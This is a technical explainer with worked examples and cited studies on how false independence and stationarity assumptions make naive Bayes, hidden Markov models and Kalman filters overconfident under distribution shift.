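# Overconfidence of Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models and Kalman filters under distribution shift

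## What do these models assume, and when is one overconfident?

Bayesian networks, hidden Markov models and Kalman filters infer something unseen from observed evidence. For example, they can infer a disease from symptoms, words from sound, or an aircraft's true position from noisy readings. They produce a probability, or an estimate with a margin of error, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

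Two assumptions make the calculations practical. Conditional independence means that once a third variable is known, knowing one of two variables doesn't help predict the other. For example, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren, but among children of the same age, knowing shoe size barely helps predict reading ability. Stationarity means that the probabilities governing a process do not change over time. Either assumption about the world can be false even when the calculations are correct.

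### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network consists of variables, arrows between them that never form a loop, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The variables with arrows pointing into $X_i$ are its parents; its descendants are whatever one can reach by following arrows out of it. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives two equivalent definitions. In the first, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In the second, the probability of any full combination of values is a product of local terms:

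$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)$$

A Bayesian network can need far fewer probabilities than a full joint table. Twenty yes/no variables have $2^{20}$ possible combinations, so the full table needs 1,048,575 separate probabilities, too many to estimate reliably from most datasets. If no variable has more than two parents, each variable's table needs at most four numbers and the whole network at most 80.

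Naive Bayes is the simplest case. One variable, say a disease, is the only parent of all the others, say its symptoms, and the symptoms are independent of each other given whether the patient has the disease. One disease and 19 symptoms then take 39 numbers. The calculation is easiest in odds:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times LR_1\times LR_2\times\cdots$$

The posterior is the probability after seeing the evidence, and each likelihood ratio ($LR$) is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose 1 person in 100 has a disease, and each of three symptoms occurs in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds are 1 to 99. One symptom raises the probability of disease to 8.3%, two raise it to 45% and three to 88%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the symptoms are independent given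 whether the person has the disease.

A network of this kind doesn't represent time, so the stationarity assumption is easy to miss. Someone makes it when they fill the tables from old records and apply them to the next patient. The assumption lets them pool records, for example by using ten years of them to estimate one table.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model adds time, with an unseen state that changes from step to step and produces an observation at each one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the model with a toy problem that Jason Eisner invented. A climatologist in 2799 wants to work out which days were hot in Baltimore in the summer of 2020, but has no weather records, only Eisner's diary of how many ice creams he ate each day.

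The model needs a starting probability (0.8 that the first day is hot) and two tables. The transition probabilities $a_{ij}$ give the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. A hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6 and follows a cold day with probability 0.5. The emission probabilities $b_j(o)$ give the chance of each observation in each state. Eisner eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one, and a single ice cream with probability 0.2 on a hot day and 0.5 on a cold one.

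Jurafsky and Martin list two independence assumptions of a hidden Markov model, that the next state depends only on the current state and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. In their example, eating three ice creams one day therefore can't make Eisner eat fewer the next, because the numbers he eats on different days are related only through the weather.

These assumptions allow a calculation that moves forward one day at a time:

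$$\alpha_t(j)=\Big[\sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\,a_{ij}\Big]\,b_j(o_t)$$

The term in brackets applies the transition table to yesterday's belief, and the last factor weights the result by how probable today's observation is under each state. Dividing each $\alpha_t(j)$ by their sum gives the posterior over today's states, which *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) calls the "filtered belief state". If a diary reads three, one, three, then after the first day $\alpha$ is 0.32 for hot and 0.02 for cold, which makes hot 94% probable. After the second day the values are 0.0404 and 0.069, and the probability of hot falls to 37%. After the third day it rises to 82%.

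With $N$ states and $T$ days, the forward calculation takes on the order of $N^2T$ steps, which is 360 for a 90-day summer with two kinds of weather. Listing every possible sequence of weather and adding up the probabilities would involve $N^T$ sequences, or more than $10^{27}$ for the same summer.

This model explicitly assumes stationarity. Kanungo's *Hidden Markov Models* defines this as the condition that the chance of going from state $i$ to state $j$ is the same at every time step, so June and August share one transition table. If each pair of neighbouring days had its own table, the diary would supply only one example for estimating each table, and the states in that example would be hidden.

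### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter does the same job for a quantity that can take any value, such as a temperature or a position. It keeps an estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$, which is the squared error one should expect in that estimate, and needs no table of states. *Weak in the NEES?* (Chen, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) gives the general equations for many variables at once. For a single quantity that changes only by random drift, they reduce to a few lines.

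The true value changes at each step by a random amount with variance $Q$, the process noise. Each measurement $z$ equals the true value plus a random error with variance $R$, the measurement noise. The filter first predicts, writing a minus sign for values that do not yet include the new measurement:

$$\hat{x}^-_k=\hat{x}_{k-1},\qquad P^-_k=P_{k-1}+Q$$

Then it updates:

$$K_k=\frac{P^-_k}{P^-_k+R},\qquad \hat{x}_k=\hat{x}^-_k+K_k\,(z_k-\hat{x}^-_k),\qquad P_k=(1-K_k)\,P^-_k$$

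The innovation is the difference $z_k-\hat{x}^-_k$ between the new measurement and its prediction. The gain $K_k$ is the fraction of the innovation that goes into the new estimate. It is close to 1 when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is accurate, and close to 0 in the opposite case.

If the estimated temperature of a tank of water is 20 °C with variance 3, and $Q=1$ and $R=4$, the prediction stays at 20 °C and its variance grows to 4, so the gain is 4/8 = 1/2. A thermometer reading of 22 °C then moves the estimate to 21 °C, and the variance drops to 2. The formulas for $K$ and $P$ don't use the reading. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.4 °C, so if the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the true temperature is within 2.8 °C of the estimate.

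The independence assumption is that the noise at one step carries no information about the noise at any other, and that process noise and measurement noise are unrelated. A thermometer that reads two degrees high all afternoon violates it. This assumption lets the engineer discard old measurements, because the two numbers contain everything in them that matters for the future. If the noise at each step could depend on the noise at other steps in any pattern, the best estimate from 1,000 readings might require the correlation between every pair of readings, about half a million numbers.

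Engineers commonly assume stationarity by giving $Q$ and $R$ one fixed value each. The general equations allow both to vary from step to step, but someone has to supply the new values, because nothing in the equations adjusts them when the real noise changes. Stationarity here means that the rule for how a quantity changes stays the same, even as the quantity itself drifts. A temperature can drift any distance, on a path statisticians would call non-stationary, and the assumption still holds as long as the typical step stays the same size.

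### Calibration, coverage and overconfidence

Chen and colleagues point out that a Kalman filter's variance matches its actual errors when its equations and noise variances are right. Similarly, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models give correct posteriors if their assumptions and probability tables are right. To see what happens when these conditions fail, we need a way to compare probabilities with outcomes.

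Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on 160 of them, the forecasts are calibrated at that level. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Out of 1,000 intervals at the 95% level, about 950 should contain it.

A model is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme, or its intervals narrower, than its errors justify. If it had rained on only 120 of the forecaster's 200 days, or 60%, the 80% forecast would have been overconfident by 20 points. In the tank example, if the errors actually have a standard deviation of 2.8 °C, double what the filter computes, its 95% interval of plus or minus 2.8 °C contains the true temperature only 67% of the time.

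*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes a common summary measure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of predictions that came true, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one. Filter engineers do distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues call a filter "optimistic" or overconfident when its variances are too small and "pessimistic" when they are too large, and they test the size of the innovations to tell which it is.

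Calibration also depends on both the model and the data. A filter can have 95% coverage over a whole year by covering 99% of cases on nine days out of ten and 59% on the tenth. If the tenth kind of day becomes the usual kind, coverage falls toward 59% even if the filter is unchanged. Ovadia and colleagues found a similar effect in neural networks for image recognition. They adjusted the networks' probabilities on images like those in the training set, which gave good calibration on further images of that kind, but the calibration error grew as they applied blur and other distortions. The size of the effect may differ for the three models discussed so far, but the same reasoning applies to them.

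### Inaccurate is not the same as overconfident

These two faults are easy to confuse. Ovadia and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting the overall base rate. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

An accurate model can also be overconfident, and this can do more harm than low accuracy. Suppose one diagnostic model is right in 95% of cases but gives every answer a probability of 99.9%, while another is right in 60% and gives every answer 60%. A second opinion costs 1 unit and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs 100, so a second opinion is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1%. A user who trusts the first model never asks for one and loses 5 units per case on average, while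 a user who trusts the second always asks and loses 1. The second model is far less accurate but does less damage because its probabilities lead the user to take the right precaution. If the first model had given 95%, its user would also have asked for a second opinion.

### Misspecification and four kinds of shift

A model is misspecified when none of its parameter settings matches the process that produced the data. This is worse than having the wrong parameter values. If someone estimates that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time, more tosses will correct the estimate. But if each toss tends to repeat the one before, a model that assumes independent tosses is wrong at every setting, and more tosses won't fix it.

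These models are usually misspecified to some degree. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) states that hidden Markov models generally do not generate the time series people observe, and that their success in applications is the reason to use them. That is a reasonable defence, but it only covers conditions similar to those in which the models have already succeeded.

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow different probabilities from the data used to build it. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) surveyed the literature and proposed standard definitions, because researchers were using different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. A shift exists whenever the joint distribution $P(y,x)$ of the outcome $y$ and the inputs $x$ differs between training and use.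 Four kinds of shift matter for these models.

| Shift in | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | How often each input value occurs | The chance of each outcome for a given input | A machine that ran in cool weather now runs in a heatwave |
| The base rates | How common each outcome is | How each outcome shows itself in the inputs | A hospital's model goes into use with the general public |
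| The relation between input and outcome | What a given input implies about the outcome | The frequency of the inputs, or of the outcomes | A new strain of a disease causes different symptoms |
| The dependence among inputs | How often inputs occur together | How often each input occurs on its own with each outcome | Two sensors start to share a faulty power supply |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the first of these covariate shift, and use the name only for problems in which the inputs determine the outcome. This shift is harmless to a model that has the right rule for all inputs. But a model may have learned the rule only where it had data, and the heatwave falls outside that region.

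Base-rate shift, or prior probability shift, is the easiest of the four to correct. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, the symptom with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability of disease to 50%. In a population where 1% have it, the correct probability is 8.3%, so the hospital's model is overconfident by a factor of six. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the repair, which is to replace the old base rates in Bayes' theorem with the new ones. This works if the new rates are known.

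No such repair exists in general for concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank it as the hardest type of shift that researchers had tackled. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in this relation, because what the model learned gives no information about them.

The fourth kind has no separate name in Moreno-Torres and colleagues' scheme. It is technically concept shift, because the distribution of the inputs given the outcome has changed, but it deserves separate treatment because it is hard to detect. Suppose two symptoms each occur in 10% of healthy people, independently, so that 1% have both. Then a new allergen that always causes both symptoms together becomes the only cause of either among healthy people, and each symptom still occurs in 10% of them. Now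 10% of healthy people have both, yet every table in the naive Bayes model is still correct. Checking the model against new records one symptom at a time would reveal no error, because the error comes from multiplying the two probabilities as if the symptoms were still independent.

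## Why does a false independence assumption produce too much certainty?

Multiplying likelihood ratios treats every piece of evidence as new. If two pieces partly repeat each other, the model counts the repeated part twice, and its posterior becomes more extreme than the evidence justifies.

### Double counting

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a minister has resigned and that he hasn't, and then reads in a newspaper that he has. If such a story is three times as probable when he has resigned as when he hasn't, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Then four more newspapers carry the story. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of likelihood ratios into a sum:

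$$\log(\text{posterior odds})=\log(\text{prior odds})+\log LR_1+\cdots+\log LR_5$$

Each story adds $\log 3$ to the log odds, so five stories bring the odds to $3^5=243$ to 1, a probability of 99.6%. That is correct if the five newspapers made their own enquiries. If they all copied one news agency, the last four stories add no evidence and the correct odds are still 3 to 1. A naive Bayes model with one variable for each newspaper gives 99.6% in both cases.

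The fault isn't in Bayes' theorem, which requires the second likelihood ratio to take account of the first piece of evidence:

$$LR_2=\frac{P(e_2\mid H,\,e_1)}{P(e_2\mid \text{not }H,\,e_1)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the minister has resigned, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the first two stories. Once one newspaper has printed the agency's story, the next will print it whether or not it is true, so the ratio is 1. Assuming conditional independence means leaving $e_1$ out of both probabilities, which replaces the 1 with a 3. A Bayesian network can avoid this by including a variable for the agency's report, with arrows to the five newspapers, but it double counts the report if its builder left that variable out.

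Double counting can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose the minister turns up to a cabinet meeting the next morning, which is 20 times as likely if he hasn't resigned. If the agency's story is counted once, the odds that he has resigned are 3 to 20, a probability of 13%. If it is counted five times, the odds are 243 to 20, a probability of 92%.

### Correlated measurements

Evidence usually overlaps only in part. For measurements, the correlation $r$ between two errors expresses the overlap. It is 0 when the errors have no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 when they move in perfect step. Take $n$ thermometer readings of the same temperature, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum is $n$ variances plus $n(n-1)$ terms of size $r\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

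$$\text{Var(mean)}=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

A model that assumes independence calculates the variance of the mean as $\sigma^2/n$, but the true variance is $1+(n-1)r$ times that. With ten readings and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so the typical error is $\sqrt{3.7}$, or 1.92, times the calculated one. The model's 95% interval extends 1.96 calculated standard deviations either side of the mean, which is only 1.02 true standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval covers the true temperature 69% of the time.

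Taking more readings makes the coverage worse. With 100 readings at the same correlation, the factor is 30.7 and coverage falls to 28%. The true variance never drops below $r\sigma^2$, so at a correlation of 0.3 even an unlimited number of readings is worth only 3.3 independent ones. The width of the calculated interval nevertheless keeps shrinking toward zero.

A false independence assumption can also make a model underconfident. If one thermometer tends to read high when another reads low, $r$ is negative and their errors partly cancel. But measurements of the same thing more often share a source of error, such as a badly calibrated instrument, which makes $r$ positive.

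### How a shift creates the fault

A model can have correct probabilities in training and start double counting evidence later. Suppose two sensors report whether a valve is open. Each is right 95% of the time, they fail independently, and the valve is open half the time. Both sensors are right in 90.25% of cases and both are wrong in 0.25%, so when they agree, the model correctly gives their answer a probability of 0.9025/0.905, or 99.7%. In the remaining 9.5% of cases they disagree, and the model correctly gives each answer 50%.

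Then a technician connects both sensors to one power supply, and after that every failure affects both. The sensors now always agree and are right 95% of the time. The model still gives their shared answer a probability of 99.7%, so errors are 18 times as common as its probabilities imply.

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor is right | 95% | 95% |
| The sensors agree | 90.5% | 100% |
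| The model's answer is right | 95% | 95% |
| Average probability the model gives its answer | 95% | 99.7% |

The model is as accurate as before but more confident. Someone who tracks the accuracy of each sensor, or of the model's answers, would see no change. A disagreement between sensors used to be the operator's signal to check the valve by hand, but the sensors no longer disagree.

Much weaker dependence still makes the model overconfident. If only a fifth of each sensor's failures are shared with the other, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 91%. When the sensors agree, they are therefore right 98.9% of the time and wrong about four times as often as the model implies.

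### Words and names

Documents are a hard case for naive Bayes because they contain hundreds of overlapping clues. Even among sports articles, the words "goalkeeper" and "penalty" aren't independent, because an article that mentions a goalkeeper is probably about football and so is more likely than the others to mention a penalty.

Bennett, in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates* (2000), gives evidence that the naive Bayes posterior approaches 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. Some of this growth in certainty is justified, since a longer document usually contains more information. But new words don't always add information, and Bennett attributes the excess growth essentially to the independence assumption. For example, if the words of a 100-word article have an average likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of "sport", together they give odds of about 13,800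 to 1. Repeating the whole text once adds no information, but a model that counts every occurrence of a word then gives odds of about 190 million to 1.

*Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* (Kołcz and Chowdhury, 2005) describes a second source of overconfidence in text. Naive Bayes uses the ratio of two probabilities, which can be large even when both probabilities are tiny and estimated from almost no data. Suppose a word appeared in two training documents of one class and none of the other. Adding one to each count, a common way to avoid zeros, gives a likelihood ratio of 3 if the classes are the same size. If a new document contains 20 such words that all favor the same class, the odds reach 3.5 billion to 1, even though the evidence is only a few chance appearances of each word.

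Kołcz and Chowdhury tested naive Bayes on three standard document collections, the largest with 209,783 documents, and kept the 5,000 most informative words for each task. They plotted the log odds of every misclassified document against how common its words had been in training. The log-odds scales run to several hundred, and with natural logarithms a score of 100 means odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1. Scores for these errors tended to be most extreme when the training data contained little related material. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the independence assumption, because correlated words and noisy counts both make the scores more extreme.

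In *Perplexed Bayes Classifier*, Carlos (2015) varied the number of clues. The task was to tell whether a first name was male or female, with 6,354 names for training and 1,590 for testing. Clues from one short name are bound to overlap. For example, a name that ends in "na" also ends in "a". Carlos measured the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies (the root mean square error).

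| Number of features | Accuracy | Typical gap between probability and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.5% | 0.016 |
| 12 | 81.5% | 0.093 |
| 21 | 85.7% | 0.173 |
| 24 | 84.5% | 0.164 |

Going from 6 features to 24 made the classifier much more accurate but made its calibration ten times worse. In a run with about 24 features, it gave its answer a probability above 0.9 for 1,474 of the 1,590 test names, and 88% of those answers were correct. About three quarters of all its errors were in this group. For the other 116 names, it gave its answer a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, but only 48% of those answers were correct, about the same as random guessing.

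Carlos then took a root of the product of probabilities, which makes every posterior less extreme without changing which answer is most probable. With 24 features, the gap fell from 0.164 to 0.064. With six features, the same method raised it from 0.016 to 0.069, so there was little overconfidence to correct. These results come from one small data set, and taking a root would also reduce the effect of noisy counts, but the pattern matches Bennett's result on document length.

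### Adjacent frames of speech

A hidden Markov model can double count evidence over time. A speech recogniser of this type cuts a recording into frames, usually 100 per second, and describes each frame by a list of numbers. The hidden states are parts of speech sounds, and the model treats the frames as independent given these states.

In practice, neighbouring frames are nearly copies of each other. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (Wegmann and Gillick, 2010) studies a recogniser in which each frame describes 25 milliseconds of sound and a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. Of the 39 numbers in a frame, 26 measure how the other 13 change from frame to frame, which adds further overlap. A person's voice also changes little in a hundredth of a second, so a vowel that is unusually nasal in one frame will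 be unusually nasal in the next.

Wegmann and Gillick measured the dependence through each frame's score, the logarithm of its probability given its state. Within a state, the correlation between adjacent scores was most often about 0.8. A state lasted 3.4 frames on average. If all its frames were correlated at 0.8, then by the variance formula above, their average would have the same variance as an average of about 1.2 independent frames. Scores were also correlated across states, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.64 for the first frames of neighbouring states in each of the 18 speakers. Between 0.12 and 0.19 of that came from the regular alternation of vowels and consonants, which makes scores rise and fall in a pattern even when the frames are independent.

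To measure how much the false independence assumption matters, Wegmann and Gillick built artificial recordings in which it was true. They started with a recogniser trained on 66 hours of Wall Street Journal sentences, which got 18% of the words wrong on about an hour of test speech. They worked out which state had most probably produced each test frame, pooled the frames by state, and replaced every frame with a random one from the same pool. The new recordings kept the same sequence of states and the same kinds of frames, but each frame was now independent of its neighbours. The error rate on these recordings fell to 0.6%.

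They also tried keeping the real first frame of each run of a state and replacing the rest. These real frames were 3.4 frames apart on average and made up less than a third of the recording, but the error rate was 5.7%, almost ten times as high as with no real frames.

Two other explanations seem unlikely. The recogniser also assumed that each state's frames follow a bell curve, but the shuffled frames violated that assumption just as badly as real speech did, and the recogniser made almost no mistakes on them. Mixing frames from different speakers could have made the task artificially easy, so Wegmann and Gillick repeated the experiment with separate pools for each speaker. The error rate was 2.0%, still far below 18%, and some of the remaining errors may have come from the small pools, which often supplied the same frame twice.

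Ten independent frames contain more information than ten near-copies, so the shuffled recordings are easier to recognise, and the drop from 18% to 0.6% doesn't mean that a better model could remove nearly all the errors on real speech. The experiment measures the gap between the information in real speech and the information it would contain if its frames were independent, as the model assumes. Wegmann and Gillick recorded errors rather than posteriors, but probabilities that would suit the shuffled recordings are bound to be too extreme for real ones.

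Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann (2011), in *Don't multiply lightly*, extended the method by starting with fully simulated speech and replacing parts of it with real data, such as the real durations of the states. They concluded that the independence assumptions cause far more serious problems than the model's other mismatches with the data.

Engineers had already been correcting for this in practice. A recogniser combines the acoustic model, which gives the probability of the sound $x$ for a candidate sentence $w$, with a language model, which gives the probability of the sentence itself. It picks the sentence with the largest value of

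$$f(x\mid w)\;p(w)^{\kappa}$$

If both models were right, $\kappa$ would be 1. Wegmann and Gillick had routinely used 16 for this task. Raising the language model's probability to the power 16 selects the same sentence as taking the 16th root of the acoustic probability, which reduces an acoustic likelihood ratio of $10^{16}$ to 10.

Wegmann and Gillick mistakenly left $\kappa$ at 16 while testing on speech simulated from the model itself, where the frames really are independent. The error rate was 2.0%, and setting $\kappa$ to 1 cut it to 0.2%. So the heavy discount is harmful when the model is correct, and its usefulness on real speech is a sign of how much the model overstates the acoustic evidence. But $\kappa$ also compensates for the acoustic model's other faults, and engineers choose it to reduce errors rather than to calibrate probabilities, so the value of 16 doesn't measure double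 counting alone.

The same mistake led them to suspect that the model's own parameters contained part of the correction. Discriminative training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce recognition errors rather than to fit the sound as closely as possible, had cut the error rate on the real test speech from 18% to 12%. On the simulated speech, it partly undid the wrong setting of $\kappa$ through thousands of small changes to the parameters. They stated their conclusion in the title of a later paper, *Discriminative training for speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence* (Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick, 2012). Such corrections are fitted to the dependence in particular recordings, so they may not suit a room with more echo.

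Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues ran the shuffling experiment under a distribution shift in *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR* (automatic speech recognition). They used meetings recorded simultaneously by a close microphone and a distant one, and shuffled pieces of increasing length. Longer pieces kept more of the real dependence. The table gives the percentage of words wrong.

| Pieces shuffled | Trained and tested on close microphone | Trained and tested on distant microphone | Trained on close, tested on distant |
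|---|---|---|---|
| None (speech simulated from a model) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 43.0 |
| Single frames | 1.9 | 3.4 | 59.9 |
| States | 9.6 | 23.2 | 75.8 |
| Speech sounds | 21.4 | 45.5 | 80.6 |
| Words | 37.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 |
| None (real speech) | 44.7 | 71.4 | 84.7 |

Double counting is only part of the damage that a shift can do. When training and testing used the same microphone, nearly all the errors appeared as the dependence between frames returned. When the microphone changed, the recogniser got 43% of the words wrong even on simulated speech with no dependence between frames, because the distant microphone had changed how each state sounds. Parthasarathi and colleagues estimated that the dependence and the changed sound contributed about equally to the errors in that condition.

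Replacing part of the model with a neural network doesn't necessarily remove the independence assumption. *On quantifying the quality of acoustic models in hybrid DNN-HMM ASR* describes recognisers in which a neural network supplies the emission probabilities. The hidden Markov model still makes the same assumption.

### Why the decisions are often right anyway

Naive Bayes has remained popular despite this. Domingos and Pazzani (1996) give a good defence of it in *Beyond Independence*, which distinguishes choosing the right class from estimating its probability. With two classes and equally serious mistakes, the choice is right whenever the model's probability is on the same side of 50% as the true one. In the newspaper example, 75% and 99.6% are both above 50%, so they lead to the same choice.

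The larger study by Domingos and Pazzani (1997), *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, tested the defence on 28 data sets. It compared naive Bayes with a decision tree (C4.5), a rule learner (CN2) and a method that compares new cases with stored examples (PEBLS), using 20 random splits of each data set into training and test cases. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, compared with 77.2% for C4.5, 76.2% for CN2 and 77.6% for PEBLS. It beat C4.5 on 19 of the 28 data sets.

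Dependence between pairs of clues is a poor guide to how accurate naive Bayes will be. To check whether the clues in those data sets were nearly independent, Domingos and Pazzani measured how much information pairs of clues carried about each other within a class, a quantity that is zero under independence. On the Labor data the average was 0.474, far from zero, and naive Bayes came first with 91.3% accuracy. On chess endgames the average was only 0.015, but naive Bayes got 88.0% while the decision tree got 99.2%. In *Bounds for the Loss in Probability of Correct Classification*, Ekdahl and Koski derive formulas for estimating the accuracy lost by using an approximation such as naive Bayes.

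The defence covers only decisions that depend on whether a probability is above or below 50%. An editor who prints a story only when at least 99% sure of it should hold the resignation story at 75%, but would print it at 99.6%. The bigger the difference in harm between the two possible mistakes, the further the threshold is from 50% and the more the exact probability matters.

Kołcz and Chowdhury measured this effect by setting the threshold low enough to catch every wanted document, as one would if missing one were very harmful, and counting how many of the other documents the classifier still rejected. On the three collections, naive Bayes rejected only 47%, 40% and 50% of them. A few wanted documents had such extreme scores in the wrong direction that the threshold had to let in about half of the unwanted ones. They then rescaled each score according to how much the training data would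 have to change to reverse the decision, and the figures rose to 67%, 54% and 60%. These figures depend only on the order of the scores, so naive Bayes must have been ranking documents badly as well as giving them the wrong probabilities. A single mislabelled document can move the threshold, but that alone is unlikely to explain an improvement on all three collections.

Ranking matters in medicine too. *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?* (Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares, 2017) gives the example of the roughly 1% of patients who can account for about 30% of healthcare costs. No classifier is likely to be accurate enough to place a particular patient in such a small group, so the useful output is a ranking of patients by risk. Double counting distorts that ranking if some patients' records repeat the same finding more often than others'. A patient with one problem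 that shows up in five tests can be ranked as higher risk than a patient with two separate problems.

Harry Zhang proposed that inaccurate probabilities don't cross 50% more often because the errors can cancel, and Stephens and colleagues develop this explanation. Naive Bayes compares two products of probabilities, one for each class, and if dependence distorts both by the same factor, their ratio is unaffected. Suppose each of two symptoms occurs in 40% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. In both groups, the symptoms occur together twice as often as they would if independent, in 32% of ill people instead of 16%, and in 2% of healthy people instead of 1%. For a patient with both symptoms, the correct likelihood ratio is 32/2, or 16, and naive Bayes gives the same ratio, 16/1.

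The cancellation doesn't happen for every patient. 8% of the ill and 8% of the healthy have only the first symptom, so having it alone is no evidence of illness and the correct ratio is 1. Naive Bayes gives $(0.4\times0.6)/(0.1\times0.9)$, or 2.7. Stephens and colleagues show why some error of this kind is unavoidable. The probabilities of all combinations must add up to 1, so if naive Bayes gives too little probability to one combination within a class, it must give too much to another.

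A shift can also destroy a cancellation that used to hold. Suppose the allergen from the earlier example arrives, so that 10% of healthy people have both symptoms and none have only one. For a patient with both symptoms, the correct likelihood ratio drops from 16 to 3.2, but naive Bayes still gives 16. At even prior odds, the model gives a 94% probability of illness when the correct probability is 76%. Tests on the 28 data sets could not have revealed such a failure, because Domingos and Pazzani drew the training and test cases at random from the same data, so any dependence that helped or cancelled in training did the same in the test.

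## Why does a Kalman filter not notice that its error estimate is wrong?

Naive Bayes and hidden Markov models can become overconfident by double counting evidence, which moves their probabilities too far. A Kalman filter can become overconfident more directly, because its variance depends on noise levels that an engineer entered beforehand. In the standard linear filter, the measured values do not affect this variance.

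### Measurements do not affect the variance

In the earlier tank example, a reading of 22 °C moved the estimate from 20 to 21 °C and left a variance of 2. Suppose the thermometer reads 80 °C instead. The gain is still 1/2, so the estimate jumps to 50 °C, and the variance is still 2. The 95% interval runs from 47.2 to 52.8 °C and contains neither the prediction nor the reading. The innovation is 60 degrees, about 21 times the standard deviation of 2.8 degrees that the filter's assumptions imply.

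The filter's variance does not depend on the thermometer's readings, so an engineer could calculate every future variance before switching the thermometer on. With $Q=1$ and $R=4$, a starting variance of 3 falls to 2, then 1.71, then 1.62, and levels off at 1.56. These numbers are the same whether the tank is calm or its heater has jammed. In Chen and colleagues' equations for many variables, the variances are also independent of the readings.

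This is correct if the assumptions are true. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair has no reason to change their mind after ten heads in a row. Similarly, if the noise follows a bell curve of known width, an extreme reading is a rare event and is no evidence about the size of future errors. Someone unsure of the noise level would treat a 60-degree innovation as strong evidence that the noise had grown. The filter can't make that inference, because $Q$ and $R$ are fixed numbers in its equations rather than unknowns with probabilities of their own.

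### How large the error actually is

To find the true error variance, let $Q^*$ and $R^*$ be the true noise variances, and let $Q$ and $R$ be the ones in the filter. If $e_k$ is the difference between the true value and the estimate after step $k$, the update equation gives

$$e_k=(1-K_k)(e_{k-1}+w_k)-K_k v_k$$

where $w_k$ is the true change in the state and $v_k$ is the true measurement error. The old error, the change and the measurement error are independent, so their variances add. The actual error variance $A_k$ therefore follows

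$$A_k=(1-K_k)^2(A_{k-1}+Q^*)+K_k^2R^*$$

The filter's own variance $P_k$ follows the same equation with $Q$ and $R$ in place of $Q^*$ and $R^*$. Both equations contain the same gain, which comes from the assumed values. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A_k-P_k=(1-K_k)^2\big[(A_{k-1}-P_{k-1})+(Q^*-Q)\big]+K_k^2(R^*-R)$$

Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a linear recursion of this kind that allows for errors in the assumed dynamics as well as the noise. Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, gave multivariable versions and traced the analysis to work by Soong in 1965 and Heffes in 1966, a few years after Kalman published the filter in 1960.

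The squared factors can't be negative, so whether the calculated variance is too low or too high depends on the signs of the mistakes. The calculated variance is never larger than the actual one if the assumed noise levels and starting variance are all at or below their true values, and never smaller if they are all at or above them. Nishimura proved both results for any number of variables, provided that the rest of the model is correct. If one noise level is too low and the other too high, the calculated variance can be too low or too high.

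For a numerical example, take a filter with $Q=0.01$ and $R=1$ that has run long enough for its variance to settle. The predicted variance then satisfies $(P^-)^2=QP^-+QR$, which gives 0.105. The gain is 0.105/1.105, or 0.095, and because $R=1$, the variance after each update is also 0.095. Now let the true process noise rise to 1 while the measurement noise stays the same. Setting $A_k=A_{k-1}=A$ gives the long-run error:

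$$A=\frac{(1-K)^2Q^*+K^2R^*}{1-(1-K)^2}=\frac{0.819+0.009}{0.181}=4.57$$

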